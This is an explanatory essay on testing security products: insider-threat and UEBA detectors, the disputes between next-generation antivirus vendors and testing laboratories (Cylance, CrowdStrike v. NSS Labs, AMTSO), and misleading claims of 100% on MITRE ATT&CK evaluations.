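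Attacks are also far too common in these tests. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used a version of CERT in which 966 of 76,622 user-days were malicious. That is 1.26%, more than a thousand times the rate in the example above. At that rate, the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 56%, compared with 0.1% at the imaginary company. The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset, but it does report false alarms per day, which is a useful measure. Its own method raised 6.32 a day, compared with 79.72 for a simpler one. A third method raised only 0.42 but found almost no insiders.

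Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, trained four detectors on CERT data. On other CERT records, all four scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On records from three other simulated companies, they scored about 0.46 or 0.47. Three of the four had 100% recall and 30% precision, the same as flagging every case in a test where 30% are malicious.

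Yu and colleagues had a stake in this result, because they made the other three companies themselves, using language models to play the employees. Moving a detector from one simulation to another also doesn't show how it would do in a real office. Still, a detector that flags everybody at a new company has probably learned the quirks of CERT and very little about theft. Five security experts rated the realism of CERT's records at 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for records of real people in a student hacking competition.

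### Trials in real companies

Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues at Oxford wrote in *Insider-threat detection* (2022) that the effectiveness of such tools had "scarcely been demonstrated in real environments". To help fill this gap, they worked with three multinational companies that tried out their anomaly detector, and they had access to real data for more than a year.

Real data solves the problem of realism but brings back the problem of counting misses. Google's answer was to simulate attacks and mix them with the real activity of its staff. The company has used its detector, Facade, since 2018. It differs from the accountant example in asking how well a person and a document fit together:

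1. One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as role, team and recent meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the document, using facts about who has opened it before.
2. The distance between the two lists is the anomaly score. An engineer who opens a design by a team they often meet gets a low score, and one who opens a stranger's salary file gets a high one.
3. For training, the system needs examples of suspicious access, which are scarce. It makes them up by pairing employees with documents that other people opened.
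4. If several people with similar colleagues open similar documents at about the same time, the system drops the alert, because they probably share a business reason.
5. It then groups what remains by person, so that an analyst can judge a whole week's activity at once.

Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade finds simulated attackers with a false positive rate below 0.01% per user per day. For a workforce of 100,000, that is at most ten false alerts a day, which matches their budget of ten investigations a day. They concede that keeping false alarms this low means missing more attacks, and their abstract doesn't give the recall at that rate. Google built the detector, chose the attacks and published the results, so the test was not independent. But they also report that Facade uncovered several real and unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction. Those finds support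 the claim that anomaly detection can catch insiders, at least at a company able to build its own system.

They don't show that commercial products can do the same. Kantchelian and colleagues say that published detectors often have false positive rates above 1%, which would make them unusable at Google. Vendors tend to give no false positive rate. Rapid7 and Splunk have both made claims about recall without giving a figure. Rapid7 has advertised that UEBA products "successfully detect malicious and abusive activity that otherwise goes unnoticed", and Splunk's *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* promises to uncover "hidden risks that traditional rule-based tools miss".

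No public test appears to have run competing UEBA products against the same attacks and reported what each one missed and wrongly flagged. Gartner's guide lists eight stand-alone products but gives no error rate for any of them. It recommends a trial of at least 30 days on the buyer's own network, and warns buyers not to choose a product for the "novel and interesting insights" it turns up there. The warning is sound, because an anomaly detector will find something interesting on any network, even one with no intruder.

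### From separate product to feature

Axelsson's paper describes systems from the 1980s that already learned each user's normal behaviour and flagged departures from it. According to *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018), Gartner published a guide to "user behavior analytics" in 2014 and added "entity" to the name in 2015. The products of that period had new features, including peer groups, personnel data and enough computing power to profile a whole workforce, but the category was also partly a new label for an old technique. The new name made it easy to forget that anomaly detection already had a long record of false alarms.

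In a 2018 guide, Sadowski and colleagues expected spending on stand-alone UEBA products to grow from $50 million in 2015 to $352 million in 2020. They also predicted that the stand-alone market would disappear by 2021. Both could happen if larger companies bought the vendors, as several already had. VMware had bought E8 Security, and RSA had bought Fortscale. Two other UEBA vendors, Exabeam and Securonix, had turned their products into SIEMs, and ArcSight's SIEM included Securonix's analytics under licence. Sadowski and colleagues counted 57 vendors that offered UEBA as a feature of another product.

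The forecast was right about the direction but too early. Splunk kept selling its separate product until December 2025 and will support it until January 2027. Its replacement comes only with the most expensive edition of Splunk's SIEM. Gartner's *Splunk User Behavior Analytics Alternatives* now lists the old product under yet another name, "insider risk management".

### Did it fail, or did it succeed and disappear?

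A press release in TMCnet's *Gurucul is Named a Vendor to Watch for Insider Threat Defense* (2019) quotes Gartner analysts as saying that monitoring user behaviour had been "so effective in helping other technologies be better" that the separate market was under threat. A sceptic could reply that customers bought an expensive product, waited three to six months for it to work, got too many false alarms and declined to buy another. On this account, vendors then included the feature free in products that people already wanted.

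The absorption of UEBA into SIEM products fits both accounts. SIEMs already hold the logs that UEBA needs, and analysts don't want another screen to watch, so merging the two made commercial sense regardless of how many insiders the software caught.

The base-rate calculation offers some support for Gartner's view. Suppose that SIEM rules and other tools have already reduced a million user-days to 1,000 suspicious ones, including all ten malicious days. If the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines only those 1,000, it flags 9.9 malicious days and 9.9 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.1% to 50%. This is optimistic, because harmless days that set off a rule are likely to trigger the anomaly detector too, and because any attack the rules missed goes undetected. But it shows how a technique could be nearly useless as an alarm for the whole company and still be good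 at sorting other tools' alerts. On the evidence so far, this seems the most likely description of the commercial products, though nobody has published the measurements that would confirm it.

The direct test would be to run the same simulated attacks against a SIEM with its UEBA feature on and then off, letting analysts review the same number of alerts each time. If the feature helps, they should find more of the attacks with it on. Vendors could also publish how many customers leave the feature running and how many confirmed incidents it flagged first. Renewals of separate UEBA licences used to be weak evidence that the feature was useful, since customers who renewed presumably thought it worth the money. Now that the feature comes with the SIEM, a renewal is no longer evidence that the customer values UEBA.

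## Next-generation antivirus: Cylance, CrowdStrike and the fight over testing

Almost nobody outside the vendors has measured how many attacks SIEM and UEBA products miss. Antivirus software is easier to check, because a laboratory can collect malicious files, run them on a protected computer and count how many get through. Vesselin Bontchev, quoted in SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017), claims to have "practically invented" competent independent testing at the University of Hamburg in the early 1990s. So when new companies began selling "next-generation" antivirus in the 2010s, laboratories could already check their claims. Several of these companies said the tests were unfair to their products, and one sued a laboratory.

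### Signatures and learned classifiers

Older antivirus software relied heavily on signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious files. The simplest signature is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. When a vendor's analysts decide that a file is malicious, they add its hash to a list, and the product blocks any file with the same hash. This causes very few false alarms, because a harmless file practically never shares a hash with a malicious one.

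But changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. Attackers can automate this with a packer, a program that compresses or encrypts another program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. The packed file does the same damage, but its hash isn't on the list. Other signatures look for a distinctive sequence of bytes inside the file. They catch simple variants, but packing can hide the sequence too.

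Cylance, a Californian company, sold a product that used machine learning to estimate the probability that a file was malicious. A classifier of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects a large number of files and labels each one malicious or harmless.
2. Software turns each file into a list of measurements, such as its size, the operating-system functions it calls and how random its contents look.
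3. Training adjusts a neural network until its scores agree with as many of the labels as possible.
4. On a customer's computer, the network scores each new program, and the product blocks any program that scores above a threshold.

A classifier can catch a malicious file that nobody has seen before if it resembles earlier malware. It will also block some harmless programs that resemble malware, especially if the threshold for blocking is low.

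The label "next-generation" exaggerated a real technical difference. Cylance's *From Finland to Israel to Silicon Valley* (2016) presents the company as displacing "archaic and ineffectual approaches". But according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, the established vendors also used machine learning alongside their signatures. Sophos, one of those vendors, wrote in 2016 that the days of relying mainly on hashes had "long since passed", and SecurityWeek later counted it as a next-generation vendor. The label usually meant that a company was new and relied mainly on a learned model.

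### Forty-eight files from the vendor

In 2017 Ars Technica reported on an engineer who was evaluating Cylance's product for a possible purchase. According to SecurityWeek's account, Cylance supplied 48 files as malware samples. Its product flagged all 48, and competing products flagged somewhat fewer. Nine of the files then came under suspicion, and tests by the customer, Ars Technica and other independent researchers found that only two of them contained malware. Cylance's product had flagged the other seven even though they were not malware.

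The scoring rewarded this mistake, as a comparison with two imaginary products shows:

| | Malicious files flagged (of 41) | Harmless files flagged (of 7) | Score in the vendor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance's product | 41 | 7 | 100% |
| A program that flags every file | 41 | 7 | 100% |
| A perfect detector | 41 | 0 | 85% |

A buyer who trusted the scores would have rejected the perfect detector. The test contained no files meant to be harmless, so if the engineer had not looked more closely, nobody would have noticed a product that flagged too much.

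Seven of Cylance's 48 alerts were false, so its precision was about 85%. SecurityWeek called the share of false alerts, just over 14.5%, the false positive rate. That rate was actually 100%, since the product flagged all seven harmless files. Neither figure is much of a guide to ordinary use because, according to Cylance, the seven files were broken malware, which office workers don't normally run.

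Cylance said it had built an automated process to test its own product and others. The process downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, then packed them to change their hashes. Some of the files were already packed, and packing them again sometimes stopped them from running. Staff began sharing the samples with partners and potential customers before anyone noticed. Cylance said it had fixed the problem months earlier and now checked that each sample worked before sharing it.

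The engineer had suspected that Cylance was supplying bogus malware that only its own product would catch. An accident seems at least as likely, since any customer who ran the files could discover they were broken. But even if every sample had worked, the test would have been poor, because Cylance chose the files, chose how to alter them, and could run them through its own product before a customer saw them. The need to check samples was also well known, as the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of security vendors and testing laboratories, had published methods for validating them in 2009, according to its *Documents* page.

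Competitors were scathing about Cylance. Luis Corrons of Panda, an antivirus vendor, told SecurityWeek that Cylance blocked comparative tests unless it could impose its own method, then gave prospective customers "a preselected set of 'malware'" to test for themselves. Vikram Phatak, head of the testing firm NSS Labs, was the only person SecurityWeek quoted in Cylance's defence. He thought the approach was sound but poorly executed.

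### Whose samples are fair

Cylance also had a serious objection to how laboratories tested. Security companies share suspicious files through large online collections, and once one product flags a file there, other vendors can add its hash to their lists without analysing it. Cylance argued that testing on such files rewards copying, and that this was why well-known products scored 100% in tests while their customers still got infected.

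These collections can also inflate every product's score. If testers choose files because antivirus products have flagged them, the test leaves out any file that every product misses. Cylance's own samples had the same defect, because they began as files that other products had flagged. Packing the samples changed their hashes, so they would not match a list of known files, but it was also the alteration most likely to make Cylance's competitors look bad.

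The testers answered that Cylance had described their work incorrectly. David Harley, an independent researcher, told SecurityWeek that laboratories used shared lists mainly to certify products, and that the lists were little use for comparing products that already detected nearly everything on them. Another tester, who asked not to be named, said that most laboratories watched attackers themselves to find new threats. The tester accepted that files from other sources could put Cylance at a disadvantage, but said this was "of its own making".

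That last reply is partly right, since a customer whose computer has blocked a virus doesn't care whether the vendor copied the verdict. But customers who are among the first to meet a new virus need a product that can recognise it unaided. A laboratory could satisfy both sides by publishing separate scores for files already in circulation and for files no vendor had seen.

Vendors disputed test settings as well as samples. According to Sophos, a competitor of Cylance, one of its customers attended a Cylance demonstration in Las Vegas and found that the presenter had turned off protections that Sophos's product has on by default. Sophos said its product won when Cylance reran the test with the default settings. It also said it posted a video of its own comparison, but removed it after Cylance, citing the licence, complained to the reseller that had provided the software. Sophos in turn accused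 Cylance of breaking other vendors' licences in its demonstrations.

Sophos also reported how Cylance did in its one appearance in a major public test that Sophos knew of, run by the German laboratory AV-TEST in December 2015:

| | Cylance | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | 5.5 out of 6 | 6 out of 6 |
| Performance (effect on the computer's speed) | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 |
| Usability | 4 out of 6 | 5.5 out of 6 |
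| False positives | 26 | 1 |

The average number of false positives was three. Sophos had an obvious reason to choose this test, but AV-TEST had produced the scores independently, and they were what one would expect from a classifier with a low threshold. Cylance's protection was good, but it came with more false alarms. In June 2016 Sophos hired another laboratory, MRG Effitas, to test both products on malware that was only minutes old. Sophos blocked 97% and Cylance 91%. Cylance could fairly discount a test that its competitor had ordered, but it had itself asked testers to use fresh malware.

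CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes a different weakness. Researchers studied Cylance's model and learned to make simple changes to most known malicious files so that the product would probably take them for harmless. The problem affected versions from before 21 July 2019. The discovery shows that a learned model had not ended evasion, but not that machine learning was worse, since signature products had long had the same trouble with packers. A laboratory that tests every product on the same collection of files would probably never find such a weakness, because an attacker has to design the changes for a particular model.

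### CrowdStrike goes to court

CrowdStrike sold a product called Falcon that combined next-generation antivirus with tools for recording and investigating attacks. In April 2016 it hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike rejected the results, complaining among other things that the tests had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS did more testing, but CrowdStrike was still not satisfied. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also include Falcon in a public comparison.

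CrowdStrike refused to take part in NSS Labs' test. NSS replied that any product good enough to sell was good enough to test, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. When CrowdStrike blocked NSS from buying Falcon, NSS found another company willing to help it get a copy, which CrowdStrike called a "sham transaction". After CrowdStrike noticed the account, it disconnected that copy from its cloud service, so NSS could not finish the test.

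On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS, asking the court to stop it from testing Falcon publicly or publishing anything about the product. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited "any competitive analysis" of its products. Terms like this can make an efficacy claim almost impossible for outsiders to check, because the vendor can advertise freely while its customers are not allowed to help anyone compare the product with others.

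Three days later, the US District Court for the District of Delaware, in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, refused the request. The judge reasoned as follows:

- If anyone had broken the standard terms, it was the customer that let NSS use its copy. That had already happened, so there was nothing left to stop.
- NSS had tested Falcon from the outside, and its report revealed no trade secrets.
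- CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public, but NSS's business would be in jeopardy if any vendor that disliked a test could block it.
- The public had "a very real interest" in information about products. The judge pointed to a 2016 law that voids terms in standard contracts forbidding customers to assess a product's performance, but did not rule on whether it applied to CrowdStrike's terms.

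NSS published its report the next day at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show. Falcon scored 74.17%, while SentinelOne scored 99.79%, Cylance 99.69% and Invincea 99.49%. NSS rated Falcon "caution", the lowest of its three grades. According to *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails* in the Orange County Business Journal, Falcon came 12th out of 13. Cylance, which had spent the previous year attacking testing laboratories' methods, came third and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating.

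The ranking depended partly on how NSS treated the unfinished test. NSS said that it had not scored the missing parts as zero and that Falcon had let several attacks through before the disconnection, but it admitted that Falcon's rating might have been different if the test had finished. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-for-play" business and told buyers to look at AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, two laboratories that had certified Falcon. CrowdStrike therefore accepted some independent tests, but a vendor that accepts only the laboratories it likes gives buyers a flattering selection of results. Bontchev suspected that both CrowdStrike's product and NSS's method were poor.

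### The tester retracts

In May 2019 the two companies settled on confidential terms. NSS retracted its result and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's statement that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

It is hard to know how much weight to give NSS's statement. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS made it as part of a settlement. By then, NSS had spent two years in litigation with a richer opponent. But the admission is specific, and the error was serious. NSS had not properly turned on the features that stop attacks when it tested whether the product could stop them, and it defended the result in public for two years. Buyers are right to be suspicious when a vendor blames configuration,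 but in this case the tester eventually agreed with the vendor.

The retraction also weakens part of the judge's reasoning. The court had expected NSS's data to be "likely true" and CrowdStrike to be able to correct any error in public. CrowdStrike objected at once, but NSS took 27 months to withdraw the score. NSS itself had argued that test results go out of date quickly because vendors keep releasing new versions. For the same reason, a correction in 2019 was of little use to someone who had chosen a product in 2017.

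Still, suppressing the report would have been a bad remedy. A judge with three days to decide could not have known which side was right about the settings, and if a vendor's doubts were enough to stop publication, laboratories would publish mostly praise. It would have been better for the laboratory to settle the configuration before the test, let the vendor check it, and publish the settings it used.

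### The antitrust case and the testing standard

AMTSO had meanwhile adopted a standard for how testers and vendors should deal with each other. NSS objected because the standard required laboratories to show vendors a test plan in advance, which NSS said would let them prepare their products for the test. In September 2018 NSS sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that the vendors had conspired to escape unwelcome tests by forbidding comparative testing in their licence terms and by agreeing not to deal with any laboratory that rejected the standard. Its evidence included an email in which a Symantec employee said the company would not deal with a testing firm that did not follow the standard.

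CrowdStrike settled and left the case, and the US government intervened the following month. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal without proof that they harmed competition. It exempts standards bodies from this rule if they meet certain conditions, including a balance of interests among their decision-makers. AMTSO claimed the exemption. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the Department of Justice asked the court not to accept that claim without evidence, because AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department pointed out that requiring 70% of members to agree is no safeguard if one side has more than 70% of the votes. It did not say whether a boycott had taken place. Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, warned that the exemption would be nearly worthless if standards bodies had to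 go to trial to prove they qualified.

In August 2019 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS's claims but allowed it to amend them. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* was based on gaps in NSS's complaint and left the question of the exemption undecided. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without following it. ESET had voted against the standard. NSS had also given no specific facts to show that Symantec's or ESET's licences had kept it from their products. The court therefore never decided whether vendors had used their licences to prevent testing.

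NSS filed an amended complaint in September, according to MLex's *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others* (2019). Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), noted that NSS dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its reply to the defendants' next motion was due. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" over the previous year. An AMTSO board member, quoted in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

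By then NSS had stopped naming vendors that scored badly, a policy its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". Readers of its 2019 test report could not tell a product that had failed from one that NSS had never tested, so buyers lost the results most useful for avoiding a bad purchase.

NSS closed on 15 October 2020 and blamed Covid-19. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020), former employees said it had been running out of money well before the pandemic, and some thought the antitrust suit had been an expensive mistake. They did not know how much NSS had spent on legal fees, so their accounts don't establish that the vendors' lawsuits put it out of business. Phatak relaunched the firm in July 2025. It now offers confidential testing (NSS Labs, 2025), which may help a client choose a product but doesn't give other buyers access to the results.

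### What the AMTSO standard requires

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how testers and vendors should behave towards each other. It does not specify which samples a laboratory should use, how many to use or how to score them. A laboratory that follows the standard must notify the vendors and disclose a test plan before it starts. Vendors can choose to become "participants", which guarantees them certain rights in return for formal statements about their own conduct. They can also comment on the test.

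AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records that MRG Effitas posted its plan and notified vendors on 20 May 2026, then began testing on 26 May. Vendors could comment until 24 August, and again in a second period that ended on 1 September. Only two vendors became participants. MRG Effitas tested six others anyway, including Microsoft and Symantec, and the record lists all six as "included". So under the standard, a vendor cannot avoid a test simply by declining to participate, which was the principle NSS had fought for.

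Whether NSS is right to worry about advance notice depends on what the test plan reveals. A vendor that knows the exact files can block them by their hashes, but it gains much less from knowing only that a laboratory will test ransomware on Windows with default settings, and six days is not long to improve a product. Advance notice also lets the vendor object if an important feature is switched off, which might have spared NSS its retraction. But a vendor may ask for settings that few customers use, so buyers should check whether the laboratory tested the product as most people would run it.

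A laboratory could follow the standard, announcing its plan and inviting comments, and still get an incorrect result because it chose unrepresentative samples. Vendors also have a large say in AMTSO's rules, although the 14 contributors to the June 2026 draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) came from laboratories such as AV-TEST as well as vendors such as F-Secure. AMTSO adopted the guidelines in September.

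### What a near-perfect score is worth

Laboratories now publish comparisons of endpoint products several times a year. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test August-November 2025* (2025) covered 17 products, with separate tests for real-world attacks, malicious files and effect on the computer's speed. AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) sets out that laboratory's test plan in the AMTSO format. A buyer in 2026 can compare many products on evidence that their makers did not produce, and a vendor that stays out of these tests has to explain why.

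Many good products score close to 100%, which makes them hard to rank. The three next-generation products that did well in the 2017 NSS test were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, and differences of that size can easily be luck. For example, a laboratory might run the same 500 attacks against two products. Product A misses one, for a score of 99.8%, and Product B misses five others, for a score of 99.0%. If the products were equally good, six misses would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The test shows that both products are good, but it is weak evidence that A is better.

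False alarms may matter more. Suppose that the same two products protect a company whose computers meet 500 malicious programs and 200,000 harmless ones in a year, and that the laboratory's error rates hold there:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Attacks missed in a year | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless programs blocked in a year | 200 | 20 |

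Product A would rank higher than B in a table of protection scores because it stops four more attacks, but it also interrupts people's work 180 more times. A is probably still the better purchase for a company with no other defences. A company that would catch most of those four attacks some other way might reasonably choose B.

Laboratories count false alarms, but often report them separately from protection. AV-TEST put Cylance's 26 false alarms under "usability", so a vendor with the same result could advertise its 5.5 out of 6 for protection without mentioning them. A count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless files the laboratory tested, because 26 false alarms in 1,000 files would be intolerable in most offices, while 26 in a million would hardly matter.

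Vendors choose which number to put in the headline. CrowdStrike (2021), which by then called Falcon the "most tested" next-generation product, announced that Falcon had detected 100% of attacks in a test by SE Labs, an outside laboratory. That is good evidence for the product, but a product can detect an attack and raise an alert without blocking it. A perfect score on 500 attacks would also be compatible with missing up to about 0.6% of similar attacks, and it wouldn't show much about how the product copes with an attacker who has studied it, as the researchers who fooled Cylance's model had studied that model. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, instead evaluates products by imitating the methods of known attackers.

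In 2017 SecurityWeek advised customers to insist on a trial in their own offices. John Shaw of Sophos thought it "close to impossible" for a single customer to run a statistically meaningful test of real attacks, and the 48 files suggest he was right. But a customer is well placed to measure false alarms. No laboratory has the accounting program that a company's staff wrote ten years ago, and the company can find out in a week whether a new product blocks it.

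## MITRE's public evaluations: one test, many claims of a perfect score

Testing security products on malicious files doesn't show how well they detect intruders who use none. An intruder can log in with a stolen password and copy documents with the tools built into Windows. In 2018 MITRE began a public test that covers such attacks. MITRE imitates a known hacking group step by step while vendors monitor the attack with their own products, and then publishes what each product recorded.

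MITRE doesn't rank the products or give them an overall score. "We're not Consumer Reports," its lead engineer, Frank Duff, said in Axios' *Mock Chinese attacks test security tools* (2018), referring to an American magazine that rates household goods. MITRE mainly wanted vendors to improve their products, but it expected them to use the results in marketing too. They did, and in some years several vendors claimed 100% on the same test.

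### How a round runs

The test draws on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as stealing passwords. Under each tactic it lists techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the first four rounds, and Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, describes MITRE's side of the work. A round goes roughly like this:

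1. MITRE's analysts choose a real hacking group and study public reports of its methods.
2. Engineers build a network to attack and write a script that follows the group from first entry to theft. The 2022 script had 109 steps.
3. Vendors install their products on the network. In the detection test, MITRE carries out the whole attack and the products may only watch. In the protection test, which MITRE added later, they may block it.
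4. MITRE grades what each product showed at each step, then publishes the grades.

The detection grades, from worst to best, are:

| Grade | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A raw record of the event, with no sign that it was malicious |
| General | An alert that something malicious had happened |
| Tactic | An alert that also gave the attacker's aim |
| Technique | An alert that also explained how the attacker did it |

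Attackers often use a program called Mimikatz to extract passwords. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, quotes MITRE's rules as giving the top grade for that step to an alert named "Credential Dumping". MITRE also marks an alert as "delayed" if it arrived late and as "config change" if it appeared only after the vendor adjusted its product.

Vendors know in advance which group MITRE will imitate, and they get a document listing techniques that might come up. But Lex Crumpton, the technical lead, said in an interview excerpted by MITRE that vendors don't know which of those techniques it will choose. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls this "a kind of open-book test".

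Vendors can also change their settings. In 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, vendors had a day after the first detection run to add detection rules or make other adjustments. MITRE could then repeat steps before running a protection test with attacks the vendors had not seen. Allowing changes makes sense if the purpose is to improve products, and customers adjust their settings too. But customers can't watch an intruder's whole attack and then have it repeated after they adjust.

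### An invented score sheet

Suppose that MITRE runs an attack of 100 steps against an imaginary product:

| | First run | After a day of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alert with an explanation | 68 | 80 |
| Raw record only | 20 | 15 |
| Nothing | 12 | 5 |

MITRE calls the share of steps that raised an alert "analytic coverage" and the share that left at least a raw record "visibility". In the final results, this product has 80% analytic coverage and 95% visibility. The vendor can truthfully advertise either figure, but if it writes "95% detection", few readers will realise that 15 of those steps raised no alert. Raw records help an investigator who already suspects an intrusion, but they don't alert anyone to one.

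Even the 80% overstates what the product first detected, because 12 of the alerts appeared only after the vendor had seen the attack and changed the product. A buyer could learn this from the "config change" marks, but an advertisement can omit them. The vendor can also count stages instead of steps. If the 100 steps fall into ten stages and the product raised at least one alert in each, the vendor can claim that it "detected 100% of attack stages".

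Suppose MITRE also carried out 50 harmless actions on the network, and the product raised alerts on 30 of them. Its false positive rate would be 60%, which would make it miserable to use. But the percentages above would be the same whether it had flagged none of the harmless actions or all 50.

### Real scores, 2020 to 2023

An employee of the vendor Trend Micro reported the company's 2020 result as 91.79% "overall detection", with 107 records of raw telemetry and 28 alerts. That round had 134 steps, so most of the 91.79% must have come from raw telemetry. Readers could see this because the employee published all three numbers. The employee also argued that 28 alerts was a sensible number.

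In the next round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues point out that those 20 steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product recorded nothing for 22 of the smaller steps and recorded another 88 without raising an alert. It therefore covered 100% of the 20 steps, but recorded only 87% of the smaller ones and raised alerts for 37%. Shen and colleagues found similar claims from other vendors.

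SentinelOne did much better on the stricter measure in 2022. Techzine reports that it was the only vendor to claim alerts for 108 of the 109 steps, or 99%, against an average of 75%. But TechSpective (2022) announced that another vendor, Cybereason, had the best results in the history of the evaluations, with "No spin or creative manipulation". It also invited readers to Cybereason's webinar. The two claims presumably used different measures.

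In 2023, three vendors claimed results of 100%. Only Palo Alto Networks claimed a "perfect score", meaning an alert for every step. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage, but according to Techzine they counted steps for which their products had only telemetry. Palo Alto Networks later described its result as 100% detection at the technique level, "without delays or configuration changes". That description rules out most of the tricks in the invented example and was the most informative of the three claims.

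It still doesn't follow that Palo Alto Networks had the best product. One technique in an earlier MITRE test was searching through files and folders, which office workers do all day. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, argues that a company might prefer a product that merely records such activity, because alerts on every technique could overwhelm its analysts. *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context*, by Elastic, an early participant, says that most of the behaviour in ATT&CK occurs daily in most large organisations.

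A good product might also use the surrounding events to identify this folder search as part of an attack, and raise no alert for the others. Nobody could tell which kind of product had scored 100% in 2023, because MITRE did not start adding harmless activity and tracking false positives until the following year.

### What happened when MITRE counted false alarms

William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates in the 2024 results. Random alerts would flag harmless and malicious actions equally often, so these products did worse than chance at telling the two apart. Booth said some others "had 100% detections, but their false-positive rate was also 90%".

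The harmless actions in the test were hard to distinguish from attacks. They included running AppleScript, a Mac automation tool that attackers also use. A product that flags 90% of such actions might flag a much smaller share of the harmless actions in an ordinary office.

The number of alerts varied just as much. Forrester found that one vendor's product raised more than a million in three attack scenarios. Counting only alerts rated high or critical, one product had over 5,000 and others had fewer than ten. Forrester estimated that storing the alerts from one ransomware attack on 10,000 computers would cost $0.006 with some products and $471 with others. At its assumed prices, those costs correspond to two alerts per computer and about 157,000. Even $471 is trivial for a company of that size, but analysts' time costs much more than storage.

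Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* says that a vendor claiming 100% is probably doing at least one of three things: showing only the flattering results, using settings that would be unrealistic for a customer, or treating the test as a competition. The third is a complaint about attitude and doesn't show that a score is wrong. The first two are serious, and buyers can look for evidence of both in MITRE's data. They can spot selective reporting by comparing the advertisement with the full grades, and settings that flag everything by checking the alert counts.

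MITRE's changes had problems too. Techzine reports that some vendors turned all of the background noise into alerts, the opposite of what MITRE wanted. A step's grade could also depend on an earlier step, so one missed alert sometimes counted as two failures. About two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack.

### The 2025 claims

The next round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) said it was the first round to include attacks on cloud services. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) noted that vendors now avoided declaring outright victory, but several advertised 100% scores in particular categories.

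Sophos claimed 100% detection. Its product got the top grade on 25 of 28 sub-steps and a lower grade on the other three, with no misses. The claim left out two results that Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports. Sophos's product blocked some actions in a test where every action was harmless, as did Cybereason's and Cynet's products. Sophos's product also generated hundreds of alerts, although Forrester says its console may hide the less serious ones.

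CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives, in an announcement reposted by SecuritySenses. Forrester's account fits this claim. Some vendors' products blocked harmless activity, but CrowdStrike's did not, and it raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, apparently because it grouped related ones. This is a much better claim than the one about 20 steps, because it covers both missed attacks and false alarms.

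The numbers behind the claim are small, however. MITRE planned seven protection tests, but one contained only harmless activity, and MITRE dropped another because it was too hard to distinguish the attack from an administrator's normal work. "100% protection" therefore means that the product stopped five attacks. A product that detected all 28 sub-steps could still miss about one in ten in the long run, even if the sub-steps were independent trials. Steps in the same intrusion are not independent, so the result is weaker evidence than 28 separate trials would be.

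The test also covers only a few of the procedures an attacker could use to carry out each technique. NetSPI, a security testing firm, criticises vendors for treating success against one procedure as coverage of the whole technique. An attacker who fails with one procedure can try another, but MITRE's script stays the same whatever the products detect.

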